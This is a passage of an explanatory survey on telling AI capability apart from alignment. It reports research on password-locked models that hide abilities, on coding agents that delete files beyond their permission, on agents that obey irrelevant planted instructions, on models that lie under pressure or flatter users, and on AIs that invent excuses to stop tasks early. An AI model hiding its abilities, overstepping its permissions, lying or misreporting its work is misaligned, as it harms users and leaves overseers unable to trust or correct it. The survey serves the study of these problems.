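Shah liked the experiment because it seemed to capture what people expect from dangerously misaligned systems, which would "know" how to do what we want but not be "motivated" to do it. A reader objected that Codex was only a device for continuing text. On this view, completing buggy code with buggy code was the intended behaviour, and skilled users of such models had learned to write prompts accordingly.

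Shah replied that he cared whether the model solved his problem, regardless of what its training had rewarded. He also denied assuming that Codex had goals. In his view, Google Maps "knows" about traffic in the relevant sense, and saying that a model isn't motivated to help doesn't imply that it is motivated to do something else. The reader largely accepted this but still found the word "motivated" confusing.

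Much of this disagreement is about whose intentions count. Codex did what its training rewarded, but not what a programmer would want. The experiment is compatible with both facts, and the paper's definition settles the matter only by specifying the user's preferences.

### Abilities that testers fail to find

The result also depends on testers finding a prompt that works, so failing to bring out an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. If testers had given the invented coding model only buggy examples, they would have concluded that it could solve just 60 problems.

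*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it does well on typical examples of a task, and possesses it if it would do well under some reasonable prompt. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because it supplies part of the capability. Nobody can try every prompt, so it is difficult to show that a model doesn't possess a capability.

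Few natural cases of hidden ability are known, so Greenblatt and colleagues created some. They trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter coding model behaved like a 1-billion-parameter model unless it saw the password. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. They knew what the model could do because they could always add the password.

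On tasks that required long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often restored performance on others, sometimes even when each subject had its own password.

The quality of the examples mattered greatly. When the researchers used answers from a weaker model, the locked model surpassed that model but often remained well below its own performance with the password. Testers with only mediocre examples would have underestimated it, and testers are likely to be in that position if a model's hidden abilities exceed their own.

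The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples as long as someone can recognise a correct answer. It often worked, but only if the locked model sometimes produced correct answers for the training to reward. On a set of mathematics problems, the locked model imitated a model so weak that it seldom produced correct answers, and the training recovered much less of its performance.

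These were fairly small models, and the researchers had hidden the abilities deliberately. In a separate toy experiment, unlocking an ability took two to four times as much data if the model had learned to hide it from the start of training rather than later. An ability that a large model hides for some other reason could be even harder to find. The experiments therefore give more reason to trust a successful attempt to bring out an ability than a failed one.

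### Revealing an ability or teaching it

When fine-tuning succeeds, it may have taught the ability instead of revealing it. Codex, for example, seems to have learned to program from its new training data. It solved 28.8% of a set of problems of which GPT-3 solved none, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues had trained it on 100 billion tokens, mostly code. They also found that starting from GPT-3 gave no better results than starting from an untrained network, although training went faster. By contrast, one solved problem is too little to teach a model to program, so a model that improves greatly after seeing one must already have known most of what it needed.

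Many real cases lie between these extremes. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can score the same before fine-tuning, and that both may improve with training. Knowing the type of training isn't enough to tell whether the ability was already there either. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), good demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would never have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more common.

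Testers can check what the training examples contained to help judge whether a model already had an ability. Suppose a model gives a drug's dose as 20 mg per kg, then gives the correct figure, 15, after training on 50 examples about other drugs. The model probably knew the dose already, because the examples didn't include it. If they had included this drug, the improvement wouldn't show whether the model already knew the dose. Testers can also give the same examples to a model that they know lacks the ability. If that model improves just as much, it probably learned the ability from the examples.

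### Measuring how much of its ability a model uses

Some researchers have tried to turn the gap between ability and performance into a score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They calculate it as

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score).

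A model that makes full use of limited abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Its measuring tool gave slightly wrong readings, so it could improve its estimates by measuring repeatedly. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model could estimate one block's height, then simulated the tower it would build if it always worked that carefully. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 cm, the simulated tower is 17 cm high and the model's actual tower is 16 cm high. The model's goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

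Most of the eight models in the study fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Prompts designed to motivate the models helped only somewhat.

The formula works only if the smaller tests capture every ability that the full task requires. Remembering to measure carefully while planning a tower may be a separate ability, and a model that lacks it would look like one that can do the task but does not. The models tested also date from early 2025 or earlier. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the same difficulty by first testing an agent's abilities, then changing its surroundings and examining its internal activity for information relevant to the goal.

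*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the research organisation Redwood Research, describes a similar problem in ordinary work. A user working mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 reports that AIs invented nonsensical excuses for stopping a task early, and that it was hard to tell whether the AIs believed these excuses. An AI that knew it could have continued would meet both conditions of the Codex test, but one that sincerely thought it had finished might not.

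### CoinRun and two kinds of robustness

A system can also use its abilities fully but for the wrong goal. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022), in which an agent learned to play CoinRun, a simple video game where it runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

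The researchers counted two types of failure separately. If the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, they called it a capability failure. If it reached the end without the coin, they called it goal misgeneralisation, because its skills had carried over to the new levels but the intended goal had not. Goal misgeneralisation became less common as the researchers put the coin in random places in more of the training levels.

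This way of thinking is sometimes called two-dimensional robustness. Ordinary robustness measures only whether a system still performs well in a new situation, while the two-dimensional version separates whether it keeps its skills from whether it keeps pursuing the intended goal. A robot that plans its movements by searching for a good route may have the right goal but perform badly in a new place because the search is too difficult. It might just stand still or fall over, whereas an agent with good skills and the wrong goal can do a lot before anyone stops it.

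CoinRun doesn't clearly meet the conditions in the Codex paper. The agent could presumably have reached many of the coins, but it may have had no way to tell that people wanted it to get the coin rather than reach the end of the level, because the coin was always at the end in training. A person who watched only those levels could have made the same mistake. An agent can therefore have a goal that nobody intended without ignoring anything it knew about what people wanted.

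### Why behaviour alone does not identify a goal

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone can't settle whether an agent is pursuing one goal well or another badly. It seems natural to say that the CoinRun agent was good at reaching the end of the level, but its goal could conceivably have been the coin, which it was very bad at getting.

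They describe a system's behaviour as a policy π, which specifies what it does in every situation. Its goals are a reward function R, which gives scores to what happens, and its way of pursuing them is a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. So

π = p(R).

An observer sees only the agent's policy π and has to infer both its planner p and its reward function R. Many pairs of p and R produce the same policy. The agent may be a perfect planner whose reward function favours whatever it does. It may have no goals and a planner that produces the same actions regardless. Or its reward function may be the opposite of what it appears to be, paired with a planner that always chooses the worst action, since reversing both leaves the behaviour unchanged.

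Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't help with such choices, because these absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. A realistic account of someone's goals and weaknesses is likely to be more complicated, since it contains more information.

Defenders of the distinction reply that the result rules out inferring goals from behaviour without further assumptions, and that people nearly always have such assumptions. For example, we can often tell that a colleague made a mistake and wasn't sabotaging a project. Researchers can also change a prompt or fine-tune a model and see how the model then behaves.

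This seems right, although interventions are not enough on their own. The policy π already covers every situation, including every possible prompt, so the proof would still apply if researchers recorded more of the system's responses. Interventions help because researchers also make assumptions about what each one leaves unchanged. They assume, for example, that moving a coin doesn't affect an agent's ability to jump, or that one example can't teach a model to program. These assumptions are often very plausible, and critics can directly challenge those that aren't, such as the claim that buggy examples leave Codex's ability intact.

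### Agents that do more than people ask

More recent experiments study agents that can complete a job but also take actions nobody requested. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, adapted Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. They removed necessary information from each instruction and put it somewhere the agent would naturally look, such as a comment in a file. They placed a distractor, a harmless but irrelevant instruction, next to this cue. They dropped six tasks that an agent could solve without the cue.

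In one task, the user asks the agent to recover missing records from a database. The cue is that a log file is damaged and that there should be 11 records. The distractor is an instruction to save the operating system's version number to a file. A good agent should use the information about the records and not save the version number.

The researchers measured two rates. Cue use, U, is how often an agent completed a task after seeing the cue, counting only tasks that it had solved with full instructions. Distraction resistance, R, is how often it ignored a distractor that it had seen. They multiplied them to get a score for what they call task alignment:

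T = U × R.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 × 0.27, or about 23%, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.77 × 0.94, or about 72%. All ten models used the same software for running commands and attempted each task three times.

| Model | Terminal-Bench tasks solved | Cue use | Distraction resistance | Task alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
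| GLM-5 | 53% | 66% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51% | 66% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 45% | 63% | 24% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 64% | 28% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38% | 57% | 34% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% | 61% | 45% | 28% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

The most capable model was one of the less selective ones, and the least capable came second in task alignment. The rank correlation between tasks solved and task alignment was about −0.06, practically zero. Ten models, several of them from the same companies, are too few to rule out a moderate link in either direction. Still, greater capability did not guarantee that an agent would do only what the user asked.

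These scores don't show why the agents followed the distractors. Any of them could have avoided writing a file, but some may not have realised that the user hadn't asked for it. GPT-5.5 described saving the version number as something the task "also requires", and Gemini 3.1 Pro called it a "secondary task", but Opus 4.7 noted that the instruction hadn't come from the user. The agents were also more likely to follow distractors that looked relevant. MiniMax M2.7 resisted 88% of distractors with no connection to the task but only 50% of those tailored to it, which suggests it was partly confused.

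Mavali and colleagues also tested Task Shield, a defence against malicious instructions that makes the model itself judge whether an instruction it has found is relevant to the user's goal. With GPT-5.4 mini, this cut the rate of following distractors from 65% to 7%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 36% to 33%. GPT-5.4 mini could apparently tell most of the instructions apart when prompted to check, but didn't do so by default. That comes close to meeting both conditions in the Codex paper. Task Shield didn't work as well for MiniMax M2.7 or Qwen 3.6, so their failures may be due more to a lack of ability. Another defence, which removes suspicious text before the model reads it, reduced GPT-5.4 mini's rate of following distractors to 3%, but also reduced its task completion to 1% because it deleted the cues too.

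*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), a related audit, also found no clear link between capability and misalignment. The correlation was −0.45 across 21 models, which would mean that more capable models tended to be less misaligned, and −0.16 across an expanded set of 40 models. The difference could be due to chance.

### Agents that overstep an unstated limit

An unwanted action can be much more serious than saving a version number. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents routine jobs such as tidying a folder. One folder contained rubbish and an old-looking file that held the only copy of important passwords. Several agents deleted both.

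In one experiment, agents received two versions of each request, identical except that only one stated what the agent was permitted to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped its permission in 3.9% of 76 scenarios with the statement and 15.8% without it. For GLM-4.6, the rate rose from 0% to 17.1%.

Qu and colleagues describe this as a problem of authorisation rather than capability. The agents could stay within the limits, because they mostly did so when the prompt stated them. But stating the limits also gave the agents information they would otherwise have had to infer. Improvement after a hint is good evidence of unused ability only if the hint adds no information about the task, so that it wouldn't help a competent person do better. An instruction to "write correct code" nearly meets this standard, but a list of permitted actions does not.

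The size of the effect is also uncertain. When the researchers also varied the wording, files and other features of the scenarios, the gap for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. The software that connected the model to its tools made a larger difference. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of a larger set of scenarios when run in Claude Code, but in only 1.1% when run in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. The weights were the same in both, so a score from one product is a poor measure of what the model itself is inclined to do.

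### Requests that leave something out

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) tested whether models can work out what a user wants from an incomplete request. When the instructions listed every requirement, eight leading models completed between 60.9% and 82.8% of 64 tasks on the first attempt. When the instructions gave only some of the requirements and the models had to infer the rest from the project, their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points.

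In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) let models ask questions first. A simulated user had a particular toy in mind but began with a vague request, such as needing "something to keep him busy". The model had to work out through conversation which of 15 possible tasks the user intended. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. The 14 models averaged between 22% and 32%, depending on the type of task, while people in a similar study reached 48%.

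The shopping tasks test whether a model can identify the product a user wants separately from whether it can carry out a clear request. All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% when they knew exactly what to buy, but they identified the intended product only 8% to 54% of the time. GPT-5.4 usually stopped asking questions within two turns and was right only 13% of the time.

These results show that a model can have the skill to do a job and still do the wrong one. They don't show that it knew which job the user wanted, so by the Codex definition most of the failures could be misunderstandings. Models that stop asking too soon are a more interesting case, because they can ask another question. But Dai and colleagues ran the models with little or no private reasoning, which may have made them stop sooner than they usually would. They also found that further training made a small model, Qwen3.5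 9B, better at identifying what users wanted, though it remained worse than people. This doesn't settle whether the training taught the model to ask useful questions or got it to use a skill it already had.

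## Experiments on false answers: ignorance, guessing and dishonesty

Researchers disagree about whether a false answer from a language model is an alignment problem. The CSIS guide classes hallucinations as a reliability problem, while an index that ranks models by safety, described in AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*, counts both overconfidence on difficult questions and lying under pressure as high-risk behaviours.

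A model might give the drug's rate as 20 mg per kg for at least three reasons. It may have learned the figure from the old edition and have no evidence that it is wrong. It may have no settled figure for this drug and offer 20 as a plausible guess. Or it may have learned 15, like the deferential model, but answer 20 because the user or the situation favours it.

The uninformed model could be misinformed or guessing, since it never learned the current rate. A guessing model has some internal sign of its uncertainty, so it could have said it didn't know.

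### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the correct date is in autumn. The variation suggests that the model was guessing, because a model that had learned one wrong date would probably have repeated it.

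Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces such errors even if the training data contain none. To show this, they use the model as a judge of whether statements are true. They take an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, and count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that, approximately,

rate of false statements generated ≥ 2 × rate of statements misjudged.

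A model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice its error rate when judging whether statements are true, provided that there are many more possible false statements than true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. If the model misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays, for example, at least about 20% of those it generates will be false. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays appear only once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those appear many times.

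This explains why a base model lacks some facts, but not why the finished model gives a date instead of saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues attribute this guessing largely to how developers score models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave at most partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to select models that guess.

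OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. If only correct answers count, o4-mini scores slightly higher, even though it gave almost three times as many false answers.

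### How much an error should cost

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering, so guessing scores better on average than saying "I don't know", even if the chance of being right is tiny.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. The expected score from answering is then

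p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering is better than "I don't know", which still earns 0, when this is positive. Multiplying by 1 − t gives

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0,

which simplifies to p > t. If t is 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 60% confident expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, so it should say that it doesn't know. At 80% confidence it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, so it should answer. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

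With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −201 on 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −56, assuming the same proportions of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions as on SimpleQA. A program that always said "I don't know" would score 0. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody had told the models about the penalty.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, told models how they would be scored. They gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but still too few. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, where each wrong answer lost 3 and 9 points respectively, all four scored below the zero they would have got by declining every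 question.

The researchers also tried a simple remedy in which a model answered twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. With a stated penalty of 1 point per error, this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 per question and improved the other three models' scores too. But when the question didn't mention scoring, the remedy reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

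### A fault in the specification or in the model

According to the 2026 paper, OpenAI's published guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. A benchmark that gives 0 for both no answer and a wrong answer leaves out the second preference, so its scoring rule conflicts with what the developer wants. Engineers would call this a specification bug, and a model that guesses is doing well by the flawed specification.

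If that were the whole explanation, stating the correct rule should have fixed the behaviour. It did make the four models more cautious, which suggests that some of their guessing came from not knowing how errors would be penalised. The remaining overconfidence comes from the models themselves, and could be either a habit from training or an inability to judge their own chances of being right. The gains from comparing two answers suggest that the models could have recognised more of their guesses. But the comparison also gave them more computation, so the gains don't clearly show that they had an ability they weren't using.

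The fault therefore seems to have begun in the scoring rule and to be in the model now as well. Correcting the benchmark won't change a model that has already been trained.

Whether the guess is also misaligned depends on how the model presents it. A student who guesses in an exam isn't deceiving the examiner, who knows that students guess, but a doctor who asks a model for a dosing rate doesn't expect a guess. If the model had some sign that 20 was only a guess, answering 20 without saying so misrepresents its confidence, even though the answer doesn't contradict anything the model had learned about the drug.

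### Sorting answers by whether the model could solve the problem

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured overconfidence by comparing what models answered with what they could do. In each puzzle, a model had to combine three to eight numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. The puzzles need no outside knowledge, so missing facts can't explain the failures.

The researchers sampled several answers to each puzzle and counted it as solvable for that model if more than half were correct. This gave four possible outcomes:

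| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable for the model | Appropriate answer | Too cautious |
| Not solvable for the model | Overconfident | Appropriate refusal |

Qwen3-32B was overconfident in 20% of cases and too cautious in 3.4%. As the puzzles became harder, the share it refused among those it could not solve fell from 100% to 30%, and it began refusing up to 10% of those it could solve. The cut-off of a 50% success rate is somewhat arbitrary, because a model that succeeds on 40% of attempts clearly has some ability. Still, the imbalance suggests a general tendency to answer, and not just random errors of judgement.

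Models could have checked some of their wrong answers. In one case, a model that had to reach 275 failed more than 50 times, then offered an expression equal to 280 and asserted that it equalled 275. Not knowing the solution doesn't explain this assertion, since the model only had to add up its own numbers. It may have added them incorrectly, or it may have learned to end with something that looks like a solution.

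Guan and colleagues then tested how training affects this tendency. They gave Qwen3-8B a reward of 1 for each correct solution and −1 for anything else, including a refusal. The model's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.1%. Among the puzzles it failed, the share where it gave a wrong answer instead of refusing rose from 65.5% to 99%. This is fairly direct evidence for the mechanism that Kalai and colleagues describe.

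Changing the reward didn't reliably reverse the effect. When the researchers gave 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, 99% of Qwen3-8B's failures were still wrong answers. For the larger Qwen3-14B, the same rewards reduced the figure from 78.6% to 23%. Guan and colleagues think the smaller model refused so rarely during training that the better reward had almost no refusals to reinforce.

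They solved this by rewriting failed attempts as refusals and adding them to the training. Qwen3-8B's figure then fell to 7%, while its accuracy stayed slightly above the original level. On sudoku, which this training did not include, the figure fell from 89.4% to 43%. The model could apparently learn when to stop, but a better scoring rule was not enough to teach it.

### Comparing what a model believes with what it says

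To detect dishonesty, researchers need to know what a model would have said without pressure. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending that somebody will accept it. They wrote about 1,500 test cases, each pairing a factual claim with a situation in which honesty conflicts with another aim. In some situations, the model is asked to make up statistics or to continue a draft that contains falsehoods.

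A test of this kind for the dosing rate might cast the model as a sales assistant for a company whose packaging still lists 20 mg per kg, then have a pharmacist ask for the current rate. In separate conversations, the testers ask for the rate neutrally three times. When a claim has only two possible answers, they also ask two related questions, such as whether a certain dose would be too high. If the neutral answers agree, the testers treat them as the model's belief.

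A second language model reads the answers and extracts the claim in each, and a program then compares the claims. Applied to the drug, the method would give these results:

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 each time | 20 | Accurate belief, lie |
| 20 each time | 20 | Inaccurate belief, honest answer |
| 20 each time | 15 | Inaccurate belief, lie |
| 15, 20 and 18 | 20 | No belief, so no lie |
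| 15 each time | "Please check the guidance" | Accurate belief, evasion |

The third case counts as dishonest even though the model gives the pharmacist the right figure, because honesty in this sense depends only on whether a statement matches the model's belief. Whether the belief matches the facts is a question of accuracy. The method can distinguish deference from ignorance and detect guesses that vary, but it can't detect a guess that comes out the same every time.

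The results for some of the models show how far accuracy and honesty can diverge:

| Model | Accurate belief | Honest under pressure | Lied | Evaded or had no consistent belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1% | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% |

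The automatic labels agreed with human labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150 cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases on a single attempt, and at least once in 42.1% of cases when the same pressure was repeated ten times.

These figures don't show that the models were working against the people who used them. In many of the cases, the instructions favour the false statement, and the person misled is a customer or a reader. A model that lies to the pharmacist for the sales company may be doing what its operator wants. By Christiano's definition, it could then be aligned with the company despite being dishonest. Ren and colleagues also built the intention to mislead into the situations and did not test for it separately.

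### Whether larger models are more honest

*TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, tested whether models repeat common human misconceptions. One person answered 94% of the questions truthfully, and the best model did worse in almost every category. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the largest of the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

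Larger models were better at reproducing what people write, including their misconceptions. Ren and colleagues report that the trend later reversed, and scores rose with size among still larger models. They argue that benchmarks like TruthfulQA mostly measure accuracy, so a higher score may show only that a model has learned more facts. TruthfulQA doesn't establish what a model believes before it answers, so it can't distinguish a model that holds a misconception from one that repeats it despite knowing it is false.

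Ren and colleagues used MASK to measure accuracy and honesty separately, defining honesty as the share of cases in which a model did not lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

The negative correlation between scale and honesty is partly due to how honesty is scored. A model with no consistent beliefs can't lie, so it would get a perfect score. Llama 3.2 1B lied in only 13.1% of cases, but in 73% it evaded the question or had no belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues removed the cases without a belief, the correlation remained negative but became weaker. When they also counted a model as honest only if it never lied in ten attempts, they found no correlation. These results are better evidence that scale alone did not make models honest than that it made them dishonest.

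They also compared how often models lied on MASK with the models' stated preferences. They had each model choose between outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report, and calculated how much more it valued the honest ones. Models with a stronger preference for honesty lied less often. This fits the idea that a model's honesty depends on what training has made it favour, not only on what it knows.

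### Whether there is a belief to misreport

Critics can object that MASK compares two sets of outputs and does not measure beliefs. A model might have learned to answer 15 in neutral conversations and 20 in sales conversations without believing either figure. If so, the answer of 20 would be inconsistent with the neutral answer, but it would not be a lie.

Ren and colleagues reply that they need "belief" to mean only that a model answers related questions consistently when nothing favours a false answer. Larger models pass these consistency checks more often. Smolin and Wilder's experiments support a similar notion, since a single number could account for many of a strong model's decisions. But consistent answers given without pressure can't fully meet the objection, because a model could answer 20 just as consistently under pressure.

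Ren and colleagues also removed the pressure afterwards, by following GPT-4o's answers with a question designed to take it out of its role and ask whether its previous statement was true. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels of honest or lying in 83.6% of cases. If a model says 20 as a sales assistant and then reports in the same conversation that this was false, it evidently still had access to the other answer. The model has to use what it knows about the drug to judge its earlier statement, even if the follow-up simply creates another neutral context, as a sceptic could argue.

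Researchers can also look for beliefs inside the network. Ren and colleagues cite studies which found that Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves from the board game Othello, represented the board internally. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its answers were correct and how uncertain it was. Such signals could help distinguish a guess from a confident error when the two look the same.

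Some experiments change a model's internal activity. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports three ways of shifting Llama-3.3-70B's activity in a direction associated with honesty. These methods raised the model's MASK score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest on known facts and smaller on statistics.

The model probably already had many of the right answers, and the shift towards honesty made it more likely to report them. A general shift like this could hardly have taught it thousands of separate facts. The shift may also have made the model evade more questions, because an evasion counts as not lying. These results make it useful to say that a model has beliefs about well-known facts, such as a standard dosing rate, but they don't show that it has a settled belief about everything it can discuss.

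### Agreeing with the user

Controlled studies of sycophancy compare a model's answers before and after a user objects. When models in the trials by Ping and colleagues abandoned a correct answer, simple ignorance was seldom a likely explanation, because the models had just given it.

It is harder to tell whether the models misreported their beliefs or changed them. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that claim new evidence for the false statement, because such prompts might reasonably persuade a model. A user's objection can also persuade a model. Chen and colleagues used requests that treated Tylenol and acetaminophen as different drugs, which gave a model less reason to change its mind.

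Testers could separate the two explanations by adapting the follow-up question from MASK. After the deferential model accepts 20, they could ask what figure it would enter in a reference book that the user will never read. If it answers 15, it was probably telling the user what they wanted to hear. If it still answers 20, the user may have persuaded it.

Sycophancy can also do harm when no factual question is involved. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

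OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably favoured agreeable answers.

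The tests before release did not catch the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial of the new model with a small number of users. None of the evaluations used to approve the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response and released the model. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

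The developers of both the withdrawn model and the guessing models had written down what they wanted, then trained or selected models using a measure that rewarded something else. OpenAI's guidelines, for example, discouraged sycophancy, but users' ratings could reward it. Since the reward was faulty in both cases, we have to distinguish dishonesty from guessing by what the model does with the information it has. A deferential model replaces an answer it could have given, rather than filling a gap in its knowledge as a guesser does.

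### Current models

A model that stays honest under pressure may still not admit failure. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored just over 88% for honesty on MASK, which tests whether models contradict what they know when pressured. The other models in that comparison scored around 45%. Yet in the puzzle experiments by Guan and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b kept offering answers to problems it couldn't solve, even when the prompt encouraged it to acknowledge failure.

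A model can also be better at recalling facts without being better at abstaining when it doesn't know the answer. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall on the AA-Omniscience benchmark, but only 15th on a measure of how often a model avoids giving a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, reports that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

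Scores on MASK now vary widely, even among capable models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a study using the same method in which about 83% of the models gave in to pressure, and stronger reasoning did not ensure honesty. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored about 48%. In the same study, 12 models played a game in which one player secretly works against the others. Honesty on MASK did not significantly predict how well the models played that role, though 12 models are too few to rule out a link.

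Anthropic's models have reached much higher scores. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 95.4% for honesty on MASK, the same as the best earlier Claude models. Accuracy on a checked version of SimpleQA rose from about 46% to 70.2%. Honesty was already close to the maximum, so it had little room to rise with accuracy.

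Developers can also reduce sycophancy without just making a model disagree more, although the two are difficult to separate. Anthropic reports that sycophancy and hallucination were both much less common in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, but excessively discouraging or moralising replies were slightly more common.

Progress on honesty has not been steady either. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models. It more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false when it judged that doing so would cause little harm. Neither ignorance nor guessing explains those answers. But the model was obeying whoever wrote the instructions, so whether its dishonesty is misalignment again depends on whose intentions count.

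## Measuring whether errors are systematic and whether capability removes them

Distinguishing ignorance from dishonesty requires evidence about what a model knew when it answered. Two proposed criteria can be checked from scores alone. The first is whether a model's errors are all in the same direction, and the second is whether the errors disappear as models become more capable.

### Bias and variance

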